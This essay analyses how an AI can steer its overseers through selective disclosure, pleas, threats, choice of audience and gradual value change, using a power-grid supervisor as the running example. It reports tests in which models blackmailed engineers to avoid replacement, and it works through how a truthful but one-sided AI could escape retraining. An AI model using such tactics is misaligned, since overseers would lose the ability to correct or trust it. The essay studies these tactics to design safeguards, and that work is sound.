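A supervisor can catch a faulty AI by its silence only if she knows that it has something to hide. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can in effect check the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know", and Milgrom left the case where she can't to others. Suppose that 80 of 100 AIs are sound, and that half of the sound ones and half of the faulty ones have a record that shows which they are. The 40 sound AIs with a record show it, and the ten faulty ones with a record keep quiet. The other 50 have nothing to show. Of the 60 silent AIs, 40 are sound, so a supervisor who requires a 50% probability that an AI is sound will keep all 60, including the ten that hid their records. The company can make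 it harder for an AI to pretend it has no record by keeping the logs itself, so that it knows which records exist.

She also has to be able to take in everything. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only a few of the salesman's facts, and finds an outcome in which he always reports the most favourable ones. She correctly assumes that the remaining facts are no better than the worst one he reported, but she can't work out what they are. Suppose one AI scores 9, 8, 7, 7 and 7 on five tests, and another scores 9, 8, 2, 1 and 1. A supervisor who can look at only two scores sees 9 and 8 for both and has to treat the AIs alike, although she would decide differently if she knew the rest. Scepticism therefore doesn't solve the problem of the 40,000 log entries.

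She must also know which conclusion suits the AI. It might want to stay on, as most people would guess, but it might instead prefer one kind of retraining to another, or want her to restrict a rival system. If she doesn't know its preference, she doesn't know which missing facts to be suspicious about.

Finally, she has to be sceptical of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was unfavourable. Without repeated feedback on their guesses, many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, and senders on average predicted this accurately. A grid supervisor gets very little such feedback because serious outages are rare.

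### What AI systems have done

In the best-known example of an AI trying to prevent its own replacement, the AI threatened to reveal a private fact. Anthropic reported the test, of its model Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. The model could read fictional emails which implied that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It often threatened to reveal the affair, and it made this threat in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable.

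According to eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced*, the model strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, such as emailing pleas to important decision-makers. The testers had deliberately removed those options. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived". The 84% blackmail rate therefore shows what the model would do without those options, and is weak evidence of how often it would threaten anyone in ordinary use.

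*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in such fictional scenarios. Anthropic has since changed its training to include documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs that behave well. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports the company's claim that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 resorts to blackmail in this evaluation.

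That is progress on threats, but a model could score perfectly and still choose its facts to favour itself. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes four more kinds of failure in recent models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

Training can also lead an AI to select facts misleadingly even when nothing threatens it. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing to hurried judges. Their models are old, so the study is better evidence of how this pressure arises than of how strong it is in current systems.

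Research on political persuasion suggests that AI systems persuade people with facts, or at least with claims that look like facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Filling a conversation with information was among the most effective ways to change people's minds, and it worked better than tailoring the message to the individual. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

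The study's participants were discussing politics, and none of them had to supervise the model or live with a decision about it. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an incident report by how many facts it contains. A supervisor might reasonably take a dense report as a sign of thoroughness when the AI has only learned that dense reports persuade. Fact-checking would catch false claims but not a one-sided selection of true ones, and the models in the study could find plenty to say for whichever side the researchers assigned.

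### Whether a truthful plea passes

Suppose the grid AI never lies or threatens, but writes to the supervisor asking her not to shut it down. Whether the plea passes the full-information test depends on what the AI tells her and on what she would decide if she also knew what it left out.

An AI's plea to its overseer can contain a fact she needs. The AI might tell her that a hospital's backup generator is broken, so a shutdown on Friday could put patients at risk. If she postpones the shutdown because of this, she is probably doing what she would do with full information. But suppose the AI also knows that the generator will be working again by Saturday, and leaves this out. If she cancels the shutdown when, knowing about the repair, she would have moved it to Sunday, the plea fails the full-information test even though every sentence in it is true.

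A plea with no checkable facts should hardly move her. If sound and unsound AIs beg to stay on equally often, begging is no evidence of soundness, and an AI that was 30% likely to be sound before the plea is still 30% likely afterward. To raise the probability to 50%, sound AIs would have to plead at least 7/3 times as often as unsound ones, and there is little reason to expect that of systems rewarded for staying in operation. If pleas change her mind anyway, they will do so in many cases where the AI is unsound, and her verdict in those cases won't match her informed one.

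The AI's wish to continue might be a relevant fact. People disagree about whether an AI's interests matter morally, and the supervisor can't settle that question while reading a plea. The company should decide beforehand whether her job includes weighing such interests. Otherwise, an AI that pleads eloquently will receive more consideration than an equally deserving one that doesn't.

A threat raises a stranger problem because it creates the fact it relies on. Once the AI has threatened to expose an engineer's affair if he replaces it, replacing it really will expose him. If the informed verdict counts both this new fact and the engineer's private interests, a fully informed engineer might well give in, and the blackmail would pass the test. Restricting the verdict to the purposes of his job excludes his private interests, but that is not enough if the AI threatens the public. If it threatens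 to cut off a district's supply unless its supervisor keeps it running, a fully informed supervisor might still give in, because her job certainly includes keeping the district supplied.

The company should therefore work out the informed verdict as if the AI had made no threat. It should still consider the broken generator, which would be broken whether or not the AI mentioned it, but it shouldn't treat the cut-off district as a reason to keep the AI running. The threat is, however, strong evidence that the AI needs correcting.

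An AI can also steer the decision by choosing who receives its plea, either by writing to ten managers or by picking the one most likely to sympathise. In the persuasion model, a manager who would accept a 30% chance of soundness needs no further evidence to keep the AI running. That manager might even reach the same verdict with full information, but the company gave the decision to the supervisor. The simplest safeguard is to have the AI send any plea to her, in a file that her colleagues can also read, along with the strongest evidence it has for its own shutdown.

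## Information that changes what the overseer values

Some of what the grid supervisor learns may change what she cares about. So far, her values have stayed the same as she learned new facts, so it made sense to speak of one informed verdict. If her values change, the company could ask what she would decide with all the facts and her old values, or what she would decide with all the facts and her new values.

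Let *V*(*F*, *w*) be the overseer's verdict when she knows the relevant facts *F* and judges by values *w*. If learning *F* changes her values from *w*<sub>0</sub> to *w*<sub>1</sub>, then *F* is transformative information. A company applying the full-information test then has to choose between *V*(*F*, *w*<sub>0</sub>), the verdict she would reach by her old values, and *V*(*F*, *w*<sub>1</sub>), the verdict she would reach by her new ones. These verdicts can differ even though the facts are the same.

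### Learning a fact, learning what something is like, and being changed

Much of the recent discussion comes from L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having that kind of experience. It is personally transformative if it changes you deeply, for example by changing your core preferences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats her example of the durian, a fruit that people tend to love or despise. Descriptions of its smell won't tell you whether you will like it, so you have to taste it.

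Tasting a durian for the first time teaches you what it tastes like but leaves you much the same person. Having a first child is Paul's main example of an experience that both teaches people something and changes them. Beforehand, people can't know what being a parent will be like for them, so they can't say how much they would value it. Afterwards they can, but they judge the choice by priorities that the child has changed.

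The supervisor can learn about Monday's outage in the same three ways. She can read that 12,000 homes had no heating, or she can spend a winter night in an unheated flat and learn what that fact means for the people living there. After that night she may take outages more seriously because she had underestimated how bad the cold was, even though she still cares about the same things. But if she helps at a shelter all winter and stops minding what electricity costs, her values have changed. The night in the flat might also both correct her estimate and change her values a little, and she may not be able to tell how much it did of each.

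Paul's critics think people can foresee more than she allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some idea of parenthood. Paul replies that caring for the sibling may already have transformed that person. Kind thinks such foresight is a matter of degree, since a person with a good imagination can build on babysitting to imagine having a child. *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* also objects that Paul's strict definition skips more interesting questions about how people could train their ability to imagine themselves.

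Surveys are another source of foresight, but Moss points out a limit. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, a pregnant woman can't conclude that her own chance is 50% unless she knows she isn't in a group with a different figure. Suppose half of the engineers who have worked with the grid AI for months have come to think that its interests matter. The supervisor learns something from that, but if the figure is 90% among those who work alone with it at night, and she is about to start night shifts, she shouldn't rely on the average.

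### Two overseers who change their minds

Suppose that on 1 March the supervisor decides to retrain the AI in April because it reports small faults too slowly. Retraining will erase most of what it has learned in two years. Until then she works nights and talks with the AI, first about the grid and later about everything else. It never lies or asks her for anything. No single conversation changes her. The encyclopedia gives a similar example of gradual transformation, in which no single coffee or dinner turns an acquaintance into the love of someone's life. But by April she thinks of the AI as a being with interests, and she would rather put up with slow reports than erase it.

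An overseer decides in March to retrain an AI, but in April, after conversations with it, she decides to keep it as it is. If the conversations have convinced her that the AI has interests, a version of her who reasoned well would be less sure, since a system trained on human writing could talk this way whether or not it had any. The full-information test would then favour her March verdict. But she may have been equally unsure in both months, and the possibility that the AI has interests may now matter to her when it didn't before. In that case both verdicts fit the facts, and the test as stated doesn't settle which of them is informed.

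The other case adapts an example by Wei Dai in the discussion of *The limits of corrigibility*. Dai imagines an AI that tells its user that he should probably value something he currently doesn't, and offers to go through the most important arguments for and against. The AI is completely honest, but its understanding of moral philosophy is slightly biased. It therefore overrates some kinds of argument, and its efforts to explain those arguments clearly also make them very convincing. The user could ask many questions, get honest answers to all of them, notice nothing wrong, and end up with a mistaken view.

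Suppose the grid AI has been spending part of the maintenance budget on power lines that will mainly benefit people in 2070. A member of the company's safety committee wants to retrain it to consider only current customers. After three afternoons of discussion with the AI, he is convinced that people in 2070 count just as much, and he votes against retraining. His later verdict seems to count as informed under the test, because he now knows arguments he had never heard. The requirement that he "reasoned well" ought to exclude bad arguments, but ethics has no agreed answer against which to check these. If the AI's bias decided the outcome, the result of that bias would pass the test.

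### Which self should decide

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied this choice mathematically. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives a score to everything the AI might do, and they let the AI's actions change that function. In their simplest example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. These are his scores for each turn:

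| Bob's outlook | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Over three turns, the original Bob gives doing nothing a total score of 30 and constant conspiracy theories a total of −300. The conspiracy theorist gives doing nothing −300 and constant conspiracy theories 300, and no plan is best by both sets of scores.

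If Bob's earlier self decides, the AI leaves him alone, which seems right. But the result depends on when the AI first meets him. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, this rule requires the AI to keep him one, and even to convert him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In the grid case, suppose a supervisor starts her job without caring which districts lose power, and later decides that it is unfair always to cut off the same poor one. If only her original values counted, the AI could disregard the change.

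Giving authority to the earlier self doesn't stop the AI from changing people either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants most of all to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI serving his present values would push him into poetry. Once he became a poet he would hate it, but the AI would keep encouraging him to serve values he no longer held.

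Letting the later self decide is worse for Bob. The AI would convert him even if it had only one turn, because the convert would give that turn a score of 100. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the common practice of training language models on people's ratings of finished answers, where flattering or misleading the raters can also earn a good rating. Letting each self judge only its own moment helps a little. Over two turns, converting Bob yields −100 + 100 = 0, less than the 20 from leaving him alone. Over three turns, converting him yields 100 and leaving him alone only 30, so an AI that plans far enough ahead will still convert him.

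Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discussed a similar problem in public policy in 2019. Supporters of "nudges", small changes in how choices are presented, often say that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". But if the nudge also changes people's values, they may approve of the result whichever way the policymaker pushes them. Likewise, the supervisor who spent her nights talking to the AI is glad that she didn't retrain it, but if she had worked days, she would have retrained it and been just as glad.

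Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes giving past, present and future selves a say, by taking a weighted average of their values. If Bob's original self gets a weight of 1 − *k* and the conspiracy theorist gets *k*, the AI should convert him when

−100(1 − *k*) + 100*k* > 10(1 − *k*) − 100*k*,

which is true whenever *k* is more than about 35%. Equal weights would therefore favour the conspiracy theories, because the convert cares so intensely. Weighing up one's selves may be a sensible way to plan one's own life. As a test of an AI's influence it has an obvious weakness, since an AI that can shape a future self can also make that self care a great deal.

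### Requiring both selves to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, under which the AI may influence a person only if every self that person could become thinks the AI's plan is at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, the AI chooses one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. The rule protects Bob because his original self objects to the conspiracy theories.

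But it also stops the AI from helping Diana. She is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is full of energy, she wants the AI to nudge her every time, even when she is tired again. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same scores as Bob, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but no rule that uses only the scores can do both. The examples are tiny, but they show that such a rule will sometimes go wrong.

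The rule also favours whichever self is happier if the AI does nothing. In a correction decision, it isn't clear what counts as doing nothing. If it means leaving the AI in place, an AI that wants to avoid retraining only has to make its supervisor's later self disagree with her earlier one. If it means going ahead with the correction she had planned, no honest conversation could change the plan unless her earlier self approved. The company could do better by looking for a step that both selves accept. For instance, it could save a copy of the AI before retraining it, so that the supervisor gets the faster system she wanted in March but can still restore the old version in April.

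### Following her wishes about how to change

Dai asked whether the AI should answer to the original user or the current one because the choice affects Christiano's claim that corrigibility is a basin of attraction. Christiano meant that a roughly corrigible AI will become more corrigible, because its user notices its mistakes and it accepts the corrections. Dai argued that this breaks down if the AI answers to the original user, because once it has convinced the user of something false, he no longer sees a mistake to correct. If it answers to the current user, corrections keep working, but the AI can shift the basin by changing what the user wants.

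Christiano deferred to the current user. He accepted that the AI would affect the user's values and said it should do so "in the way that the user wants", so that people are no worse off than if they had reflected on their own. He didn't expect to eliminate moral error, since people also make mistakes without an AI. But an AI could follow the same reasoning as its user and be careful about irreversible commitments.

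As supervisors, Bob and Diana differ in how they want to change. Bob presumably doesn't want an AI to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, whereas Diana may have bought a personal trainer because she knows what she is like when tired. Carroll and colleagues' model can't express such wishes directly, so they suggest extending it to let a person also score a change from one outlook to another.

| Who decides | Bob | Diana | Supervisor on night shifts | Committee member |
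|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | Leave him alone | Leave her alone | Retrain | Retrain |
| Later self | Convert him | Nudge her | Keep it as it is | Keep it as it is |
| Both must agree | Leave him alone | Leave her alone | No verdict without a default | No verdict without a default |
| Earlier wishes about how to change | Leave him alone | Nudge her, if she wanted a trainer for this | Retrain, if she had ruled out changing her mind this way | Keep it as it is, if he had welcomed such arguments |

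This seems the best of the four rules, but it depends on the overseer having such wishes. Dai replied that a user may have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, so the AI's own tendencies would largely determine the change. Small errors in its understanding of those wishes could also add up to large changes. Christiano agreed that these were open problems but thought them less urgent than making AI corrigible. He also suggested that compulsory schooling, new kinds of jobs, weaker family ties and declining religion may have changed people's values, without their approval, more than AI will. Dai expected AI to have a much greater effect than earlier technology, because most conversations between people may one day pass through it.

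The company can make the wishes less vague by asking for them early. Before her first night shift, the supervisor could write down that she is willing to change her mind about the AI's interests after reading researchers who disagree, but not after talking only to the AI. She might be wrong, and may want to revise this later, but her colleagues would at least know that she had changed it and what preceded the change.

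### Why her behaviour can't settle the matter

It would help to know whether the AI changed the supervisor's values or merely got her to act against them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't tell which happened from her behaviour without further assumptions, even if we observe all of it.

A person can be modelled as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns what the person wants into what they do, including any irrationality. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. A supervisor who retrains faulty AIs may want a reliable power grid and plan well, or she may want blackouts and plan badly.

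Choosing the simplest explanation of the overseer's behavior may not reveal what she values. If we replace each of her goals with its opposite, and her planner with one that always gets things backwards, the resulting explanation is nearly as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest of all, such as that she wants nothing and just behaves as she does.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to manipulation. Suppose a person acts sensibly on her original values if the AI leaves her alone, and does something else if it intervenes. Three explanations fit everything she does:

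- She is rational in both situations, and the intervention changed her values.
- Her values changed and she stopped being rational, but by luck she still does what the new values favour.
- Her values are the same as ever, and the AI has made her act against them.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose to detect whether an AI has overridden its supervisor's values by measuring regret, which is how much worse her behaviour serves a reward function than the best alternative would have. Suppose that by her values in March, retraining the AI is worth 60 and keeping it is worth 20. If she decides in April to keep it, her decision has a regret of 40 by her March values but none by her April values. Regret can therefore be used to detect an override only after someone has decided which values are really hers. Armstrong and Mindermann also admit that their measure has no natural zero. An AI that fails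 to make its supervisor perfectly rational also counts as overriding her, because their model doesn't include a person's right to run her own mind.

An AI that is trying to serve its supervisor's values may have a reason to override them. Suppose it can either leave her alone, which is worth 60 by her original values, or give her new values that are very easy to satisfy. Her resulting behaviour would be worth 100 by the new values and 59.8 by the original ones. If the AI thinks there is just a 1% chance that whatever she ends up valuing counts as her true values, the expected value of changing them is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 59.8, or about 60.2. This is more than 60, so the AI changes her values.

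People can still sometimes distinguish what someone wants from the mistakes she makes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that humans make such judgments about one another all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond what they observe. The supervisor's colleagues could reasonably say that she isn't herself after three nights without sleep. Knowing how she reached her decision would also help, and they can ask her. But her answer is also behaviour, and it is useful only if they assume that people usually know their own reasons. The company can't avoid these assumptions by leaving the judgment to an AI that has watched her for years, because the AI would need them too.

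### More than one way to become informed

Even if the company decides to follow the supervisor's fully informed values, there may be no single set of them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued this in 2021 about the popular view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. He imagines a fully informed version of himself, which would need a brain the size of a galaxy. It might pass over a world of happy puppies for one filled with patterns of light, computing something the ordinary Carlsmith can't understand. It is unclear whether this version of him has discovered something precious or gone mad.

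A more everyday example of his is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who hasn't read it would call its effect brainwashing, but after reading it would call the same effect insight. This raises the question of whether being fully informed includes having read the novel. Even if someone eventually reads and experiences everything, the order may affect which values they end up with. Order can also affect what people believe, but an ideal reasoner would correct for that. If two orders lead to the same beliefs but different values, there may be nothing to correct.

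Suppose the supervisor spends Wednesday talking with the AI and Thursday in a hospital that lost power. She might arrive at the hospital thinking of the AI as a colleague who made a mistake, and decide to keep it. If she goes to the hospital first, she might start the conversation thinking of the AI as the thing that endangered the patients, and decide to retrain it. She knows the same facts by Thursday evening in either case.

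The company could try to pick the best route, but Carlsmith considers several ways to do so and finds problems with each. Full information alone doesn't settle conflicts between a person's values. Adding requirements such as calm, empathy or a vivid imagination brings in value judgments that need defending. Following the person's own views about how to reflect won't help if they are torn, and it leaves no room for those views to be wrong. Asking their idealised self which route to take is circular, and the test is too easy to pass, since a successfully brainwashed person may be grateful for the brainwashing.

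He concludes that people can't leave the whole question to an idealised self, because they have to decide which of their possible selves to listen to. An overseer who chooses how to become informed is therefore partly choosing the verdict. If the AI arranges the supervisor's week, it makes part of that choice for her, even if every appointment is useful and everything she hears is true.

### Accepting only what every reasonable route supports

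One reply is to count a verdict as informed only if the overseer would reach it by every reasonable route. If *r* stands for a route and *w<sub>r</sub>* for the values she would have at the end of it, a verdict *v* passes if

*V*(*F*, *w<sub>r</sub>*) = *v* for every reasonable *r*.

The routes will often disagree about what to do, but they may still agree that some options are wrong. Suppose the company considers four routes, two of which would lead the supervisor to retrain the AI, one to restrict it, and one to restrict it and order an audit. No verdict passes the test, but leaving the AI unchanged is wrong on all four routes. If the AI had persuaded her to leave it unchanged, the company could reject its influence without knowing which route is best. Carlsmith similarly expects that most of his possible idealised selves would agree on many things, such as that he shouldn't devote his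 life to eating bricks.

Someone still has to decide which routes are reasonable. If weeks of private conversation with the AI count as a reasonable route, the AI can block any verdict by steering that route to a different conclusion from the rest. If the company excludes every route that leads to a surprising conclusion, the supervisor can never learn that her values were wrong. The list is easier to defend if people who disagree about AI draw it up before there is a decision to make. Even if all the routes agree, their conclusion could be wrong, because they start from the same person and may share her blind spots.

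Another reply is that many overseers shouldn't use their own changing values, because their verdicts have to keep to the purposes of the job. If the company has decided that the supervisor's job doesn't include weighing the AI's interests, her informed verdict is still to retrain the AI, however fond of it she has become. This reply works for most of a supervisor's decisions, but it doesn't help the safety committee, whose members decide which values the rules should reflect.

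Christiano's advice to be careful about irreversible steps seems right for the committee, which can probably take months over a question that the supervisor would have to answer by Friday. Dai doubted that such caution would work well if everything else were changing very fast. An easier precaution is to include members who haven't discussed the question with the AI. Their view shouldn't count for more just because it is closer to what everyone thought before, since the committee could then never learn from an argument. But if they read the same arguments and remain unconvinced, the others have reason to ask how much of their new view came from the arguments and how much from enjoying three afternoons of conversation with the AI.

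## Truths that do harm when told

A true report can do harm even if nobody chose its contents to mislead. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it, and he describes more than 30 kinds. An overseer has to deal mainly with truths that endanger other people, hurt her, or worsen her judgment.

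The grid supervisor could meet one of each this week:

- The commands: the AI overrode the alarm because somebody had sent it three commands that make it ignore high temperatures. Anyone with a contractor's login can send them.
- The schedule: on Sunday the supervisor herself approved maintenance that left a hospital with one power line instead of two. A patient died there during Monday's outage.
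- The recording: a man calls for an ambulance while the battery in his wife's ventilator runs out.

The commands are what Bostrom calls a data hazard, like the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Leaving out the details may not make a report about them safe. Bostrom points out that a general idea can be enough for a skilled attacker, and that even published facts become more dangerous when someone draws attention to them, because the attacker no longer has to search for the best target. A report that said only that contractors can disable the alarms would still help a saboteur. But the supervisor needs to know about the commands, since retraining may be pointless if they still work afterwards. Her informed verdict should therefore take them into account, even though they should be kept out of a report that 60 people will read.

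Seeing the schedule will hurt the supervisor. Bostrom's example of this kind of harm is a dying mother whose only son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter with the news is slow to arrive, she dies in peace. He doesn't conclude that she is better off without it, because she may need to change her will, and some theories of well-being hold that it is bad to live in ignorance of what matters most to you. The supervisor has an even stronger reason to know, because other people depend on her decision and the missing line helps explain why the outage did so much damage. The schedule also gives her a motive to blame the AI. If the company thinks guilt or self-interest will cloud her judgment, it should give the decision to someone else rather than hide the schedule from her.

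The recording is harder to deal with. It is not evidence of what caused the outage, but hearing it may make the supervisor want to punish something. Bostrom calls this an evocation hazard, in which a vivid description can set off reactions that a dry account of the same event would not. Yet full-information theories, from Sidgwick's onwards, have generally required more vividness. The recording also shows how bad an outage is for a patient at home, which matters when she decides how much risk to accept, but not when she decides whether the AI was at fault. She could determine the cause before listening to the recording.

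### Judgments that improve with less information

People often arrange not to know things. Bostrom mentions juries, anonymous reviewers and drug trials. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who received the drug, so their hopes can't bias what they report.

He also cites an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated a figure about African countries. Those who saw a higher number gave higher estimates, although the number was irrelevant. Leaving out an irrelevant number is easy to defend. It is more surprising that a relevant fact can do harm, even among people who reason well.

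Bostrom illustrates this with drivers on their way to a festival who reach a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver has a two in three chance of remembering the correct way. If the first two cars turn right, the third driver should follow them even if he remembers left, and so should everyone behind him, so the whole line may get lost. In thick fog, the drivers couldn't see which way the others turned and would have to rely on their own memories, so about two thirds would arrive.

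Hearing each other's votes can also make a committee less accurate. If nine members each have an independent two in three chance of judging correctly whether the AI is at fault, and they vote in secret, the majority is right about 86% of the time. If they vote aloud in turn, each sensibly joins whichever side is two votes ahead, and the majority is right only about 79% of the time. A member who follows the others is more likely to be right than if she had voted alone, but her vote adds nothing to what the group knows. The company should therefore collect all nine verdicts before any member sees another's.

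An audience can also make people less frank. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets US monetary policy. The study found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts discouraged dissent and seemed to lower the quality of debate. A safety committee might have the same trouble if its members knew the AI would read the minutes.

Hiding who wrote something can prevent bias, but it can also withhold a fact that the reader or listener considers relevant. Egonsson (2006), in *Hypotetiska preferenser* (Swedish for "hypothetical preferences"), distinguishes two ways that a belief about a piece's composer can affect a listener. Someone prejudiced against computer music may not listen closely enough to notice that a piece is beautiful. Someone else may hear everything in the piece and still value it less on learning that a computer wrote it rather than Schubert. Hiding the composer helps the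 first listener but deprives the second of something he counts as a reason.

If an engineer comparing two explanations of the outage learns that the AI wrote one of them, she might skim that one out of prejudice, or she might read it carefully and then trust it less because the AI has a stake in the result. The company can allow for both reactions by having her judge the explanations without names and then telling her who wrote each one.

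### What courts keep from juries

American federal courts have a general rule for facts that are relevant but harmful to judgment. Under Rule 401 in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Rule 403 lets a court exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers substantially outweigh its value as proof. These include unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury and wasting time. The official notes define unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", commonly an emotional one.

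Evidence isn't unfair just because it hurts one side. If it were, a treatise's section on *Rule 403 "Balancing"* points out, confessions would be the first evidence excluded. The rule is meant to exclude evidence that a jury can't evaluate rationally. By this standard, a court might exclude the recording, but it would have no reason to exclude the override. An AI that called the override prejudicial would mean only that the override was unfavourable.

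Under the notes, judges should also consider gentler remedies, such as instructing the jury how to use the evidence or proving the same point another way. It is often better to change how a fact is presented than to withhold it. In the grid case, a sentence saying that a patient at home lost power for 40 minutes would convey most of what the recording does, with less risk of making the supervisor angry.

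The AI's earlier overrides belong in the report because the supervisor is deciding whether to go on trusting it with the grid. An AI with something to hide might find Rule 404 a more tempting precedent for leaving them out, since the rule generally forbids using a person's other misdeeds to show that he acted in character on a particular occasion. But under the notes to the rule, cases are different where character is itself the issue, as when a court must decide whether someone negligently lent a car to an incompetent driver. The AI's character is likewise the issue in the supervisor's decision.

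In a jury trial, the judge who rules on the evidence has no stake in the verdict, and the jurors needn't see what the judge excludes. Either side can argue for excluding evidence, but only the judge can decide. The grid company has no such judge unless it appoints one, and if it lets the AI decide what to exclude, the AI is in the position of a defendant ruling on the evidence in its own trial.

### What harmful truths do to the test

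If the informed verdict is based on every truth and on the supervisor's real reactions to those truths, the recording may make even her fully informed self angry enough to retrain a sound AI. Shemmer reports that Rosati had a similar worry about the ideal itself. She argued that becoming fully informed would change a person so much that we couldn't be sure it hadn't given her repugnant traits.

The test is meant to prevent this by requiring the supervisor to reason well, so her informed self hears the recording but gives it no weight on the question of fault. The real supervisor may not manage that. Her verdict may then differ from her informed one if the AI includes the recording, and match it if the AI leaves the recording out. So in this case the test favours an AI that keeps a true fact from its overseer.

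Egonsson retells an example by the philosopher Michael Smith, in which a man has suffered a humiliating defeat at squash and wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A rational version of him would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the real man to smile and leave the court quickly, because that is the only way the real man can control himself. The informed supervisor, acting as an ideal advisor, could likewise advise the real supervisor not to listen to the call yet.

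This is sensible advice about the recording, but an AI could similarly argue that she overreacts to overrides and so will judge better without hearing of this one. The AI could argue this without lying if it overestimated how badly she reasons, and training that rewarded it for staying in operation would encourage that mistake. The company could instead remove harmful truths from the list of relevant facts, but it would first have to know what they are, and at the start of the week only the AI might know.

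Some invented numbers show how much depends on the AI's honesty. Let the AI leave out one fact in each of 100 outages because it considers the fact distorting. In *n* of these outages the fact is really evidence of a fault, and the supervisor keeps a faulty AI at a cost of 50. In the rest the AI is sound, and hearing the fact would have made her retrain it half the time at a cost of 20. The total costs are:

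- the AI withholds the facts: 50*n*
- the AI tells her: 10(100 − *n*)

Withholding does better as long as *n* is 16 or less, so a little abuse wouldn't make the practice worthless. But the company can't learn *n* from the supervisor, who never saw the facts. To find it, someone would have to review the omissions afterwards and count how many pointed to a fault.

### The doctor's privilege to stay silent

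Doctors have long been allowed, within limits, to withhold harmful truths. Lawyers call this therapeutic privilege. In *Canterbury v. Spence*, the American case about the back operation, the court recognised the privilege where the truth would leave a patient too ill or distressed to decide rationally, complicate treatment, or cause psychological harm. The court added that the doctor might still have to tell a close relative instead.

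Such a privilege is easy to abuse. Most news of a serious risk is upsetting, and a surgeon who wants to operate has an incentive to think his patient is fragile. The court therefore warned that a broad privilege could defeat the purpose of the duty to disclose. A doctor may not keep quiet merely because the patient might refuse treatment that he thinks she needs. The court also made the doctor responsible for producing evidence that the privilege applied, partly because usually only the doctor has that evidence.

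In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court accepted a similar exception for cases where a doctor reasonably believes that telling the patient would seriously damage her health. It added that doctors must not use the exception to stop a patient from making a choice the doctors consider bad for her.

Both courts separate the harm of knowing a fact from the harm of what the patient may decide once she knows it. A company could draw the same line and forbid its AI to withhold information on the grounds that the overseer might correct the AI. That rule would cover the override, but it works less well for the recording, where the feared harm is a bad decision. The closest precedent there is the patient too distressed to decide rationally. Applying it would require someone to distinguish a supervisor who can't think straight from one who has thought carefully and wants to retrain the AI, and the AI is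 a poor choice to make that judgment.

There is also less reason to give an AI a doctor's privilege of withholding harmful truths. That privilege protects a patient who has to decide for herself, but if the truth leaves a supervisor unable to decide, a colleague can take over. A supervisor can also have the AI retrained, which a patient can't do with her doctor.

### What the alternatives would cost on Friday

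The company could have the AI send a harmful fact to a different overseer. A security officer could receive the three commands, find out whether they would survive retraining, and give the supervisor the answer without the details. This might take one of her four remaining days, and she would have to trust his answer. He would also gain some of her authority, because he would know more than she did. The company should name him in advance so that the AI can't pick somebody lenient. He could also keep a threat from her until she had decided, since Bostrom notes that blackmail can't work on someone who hasn't heard about it.

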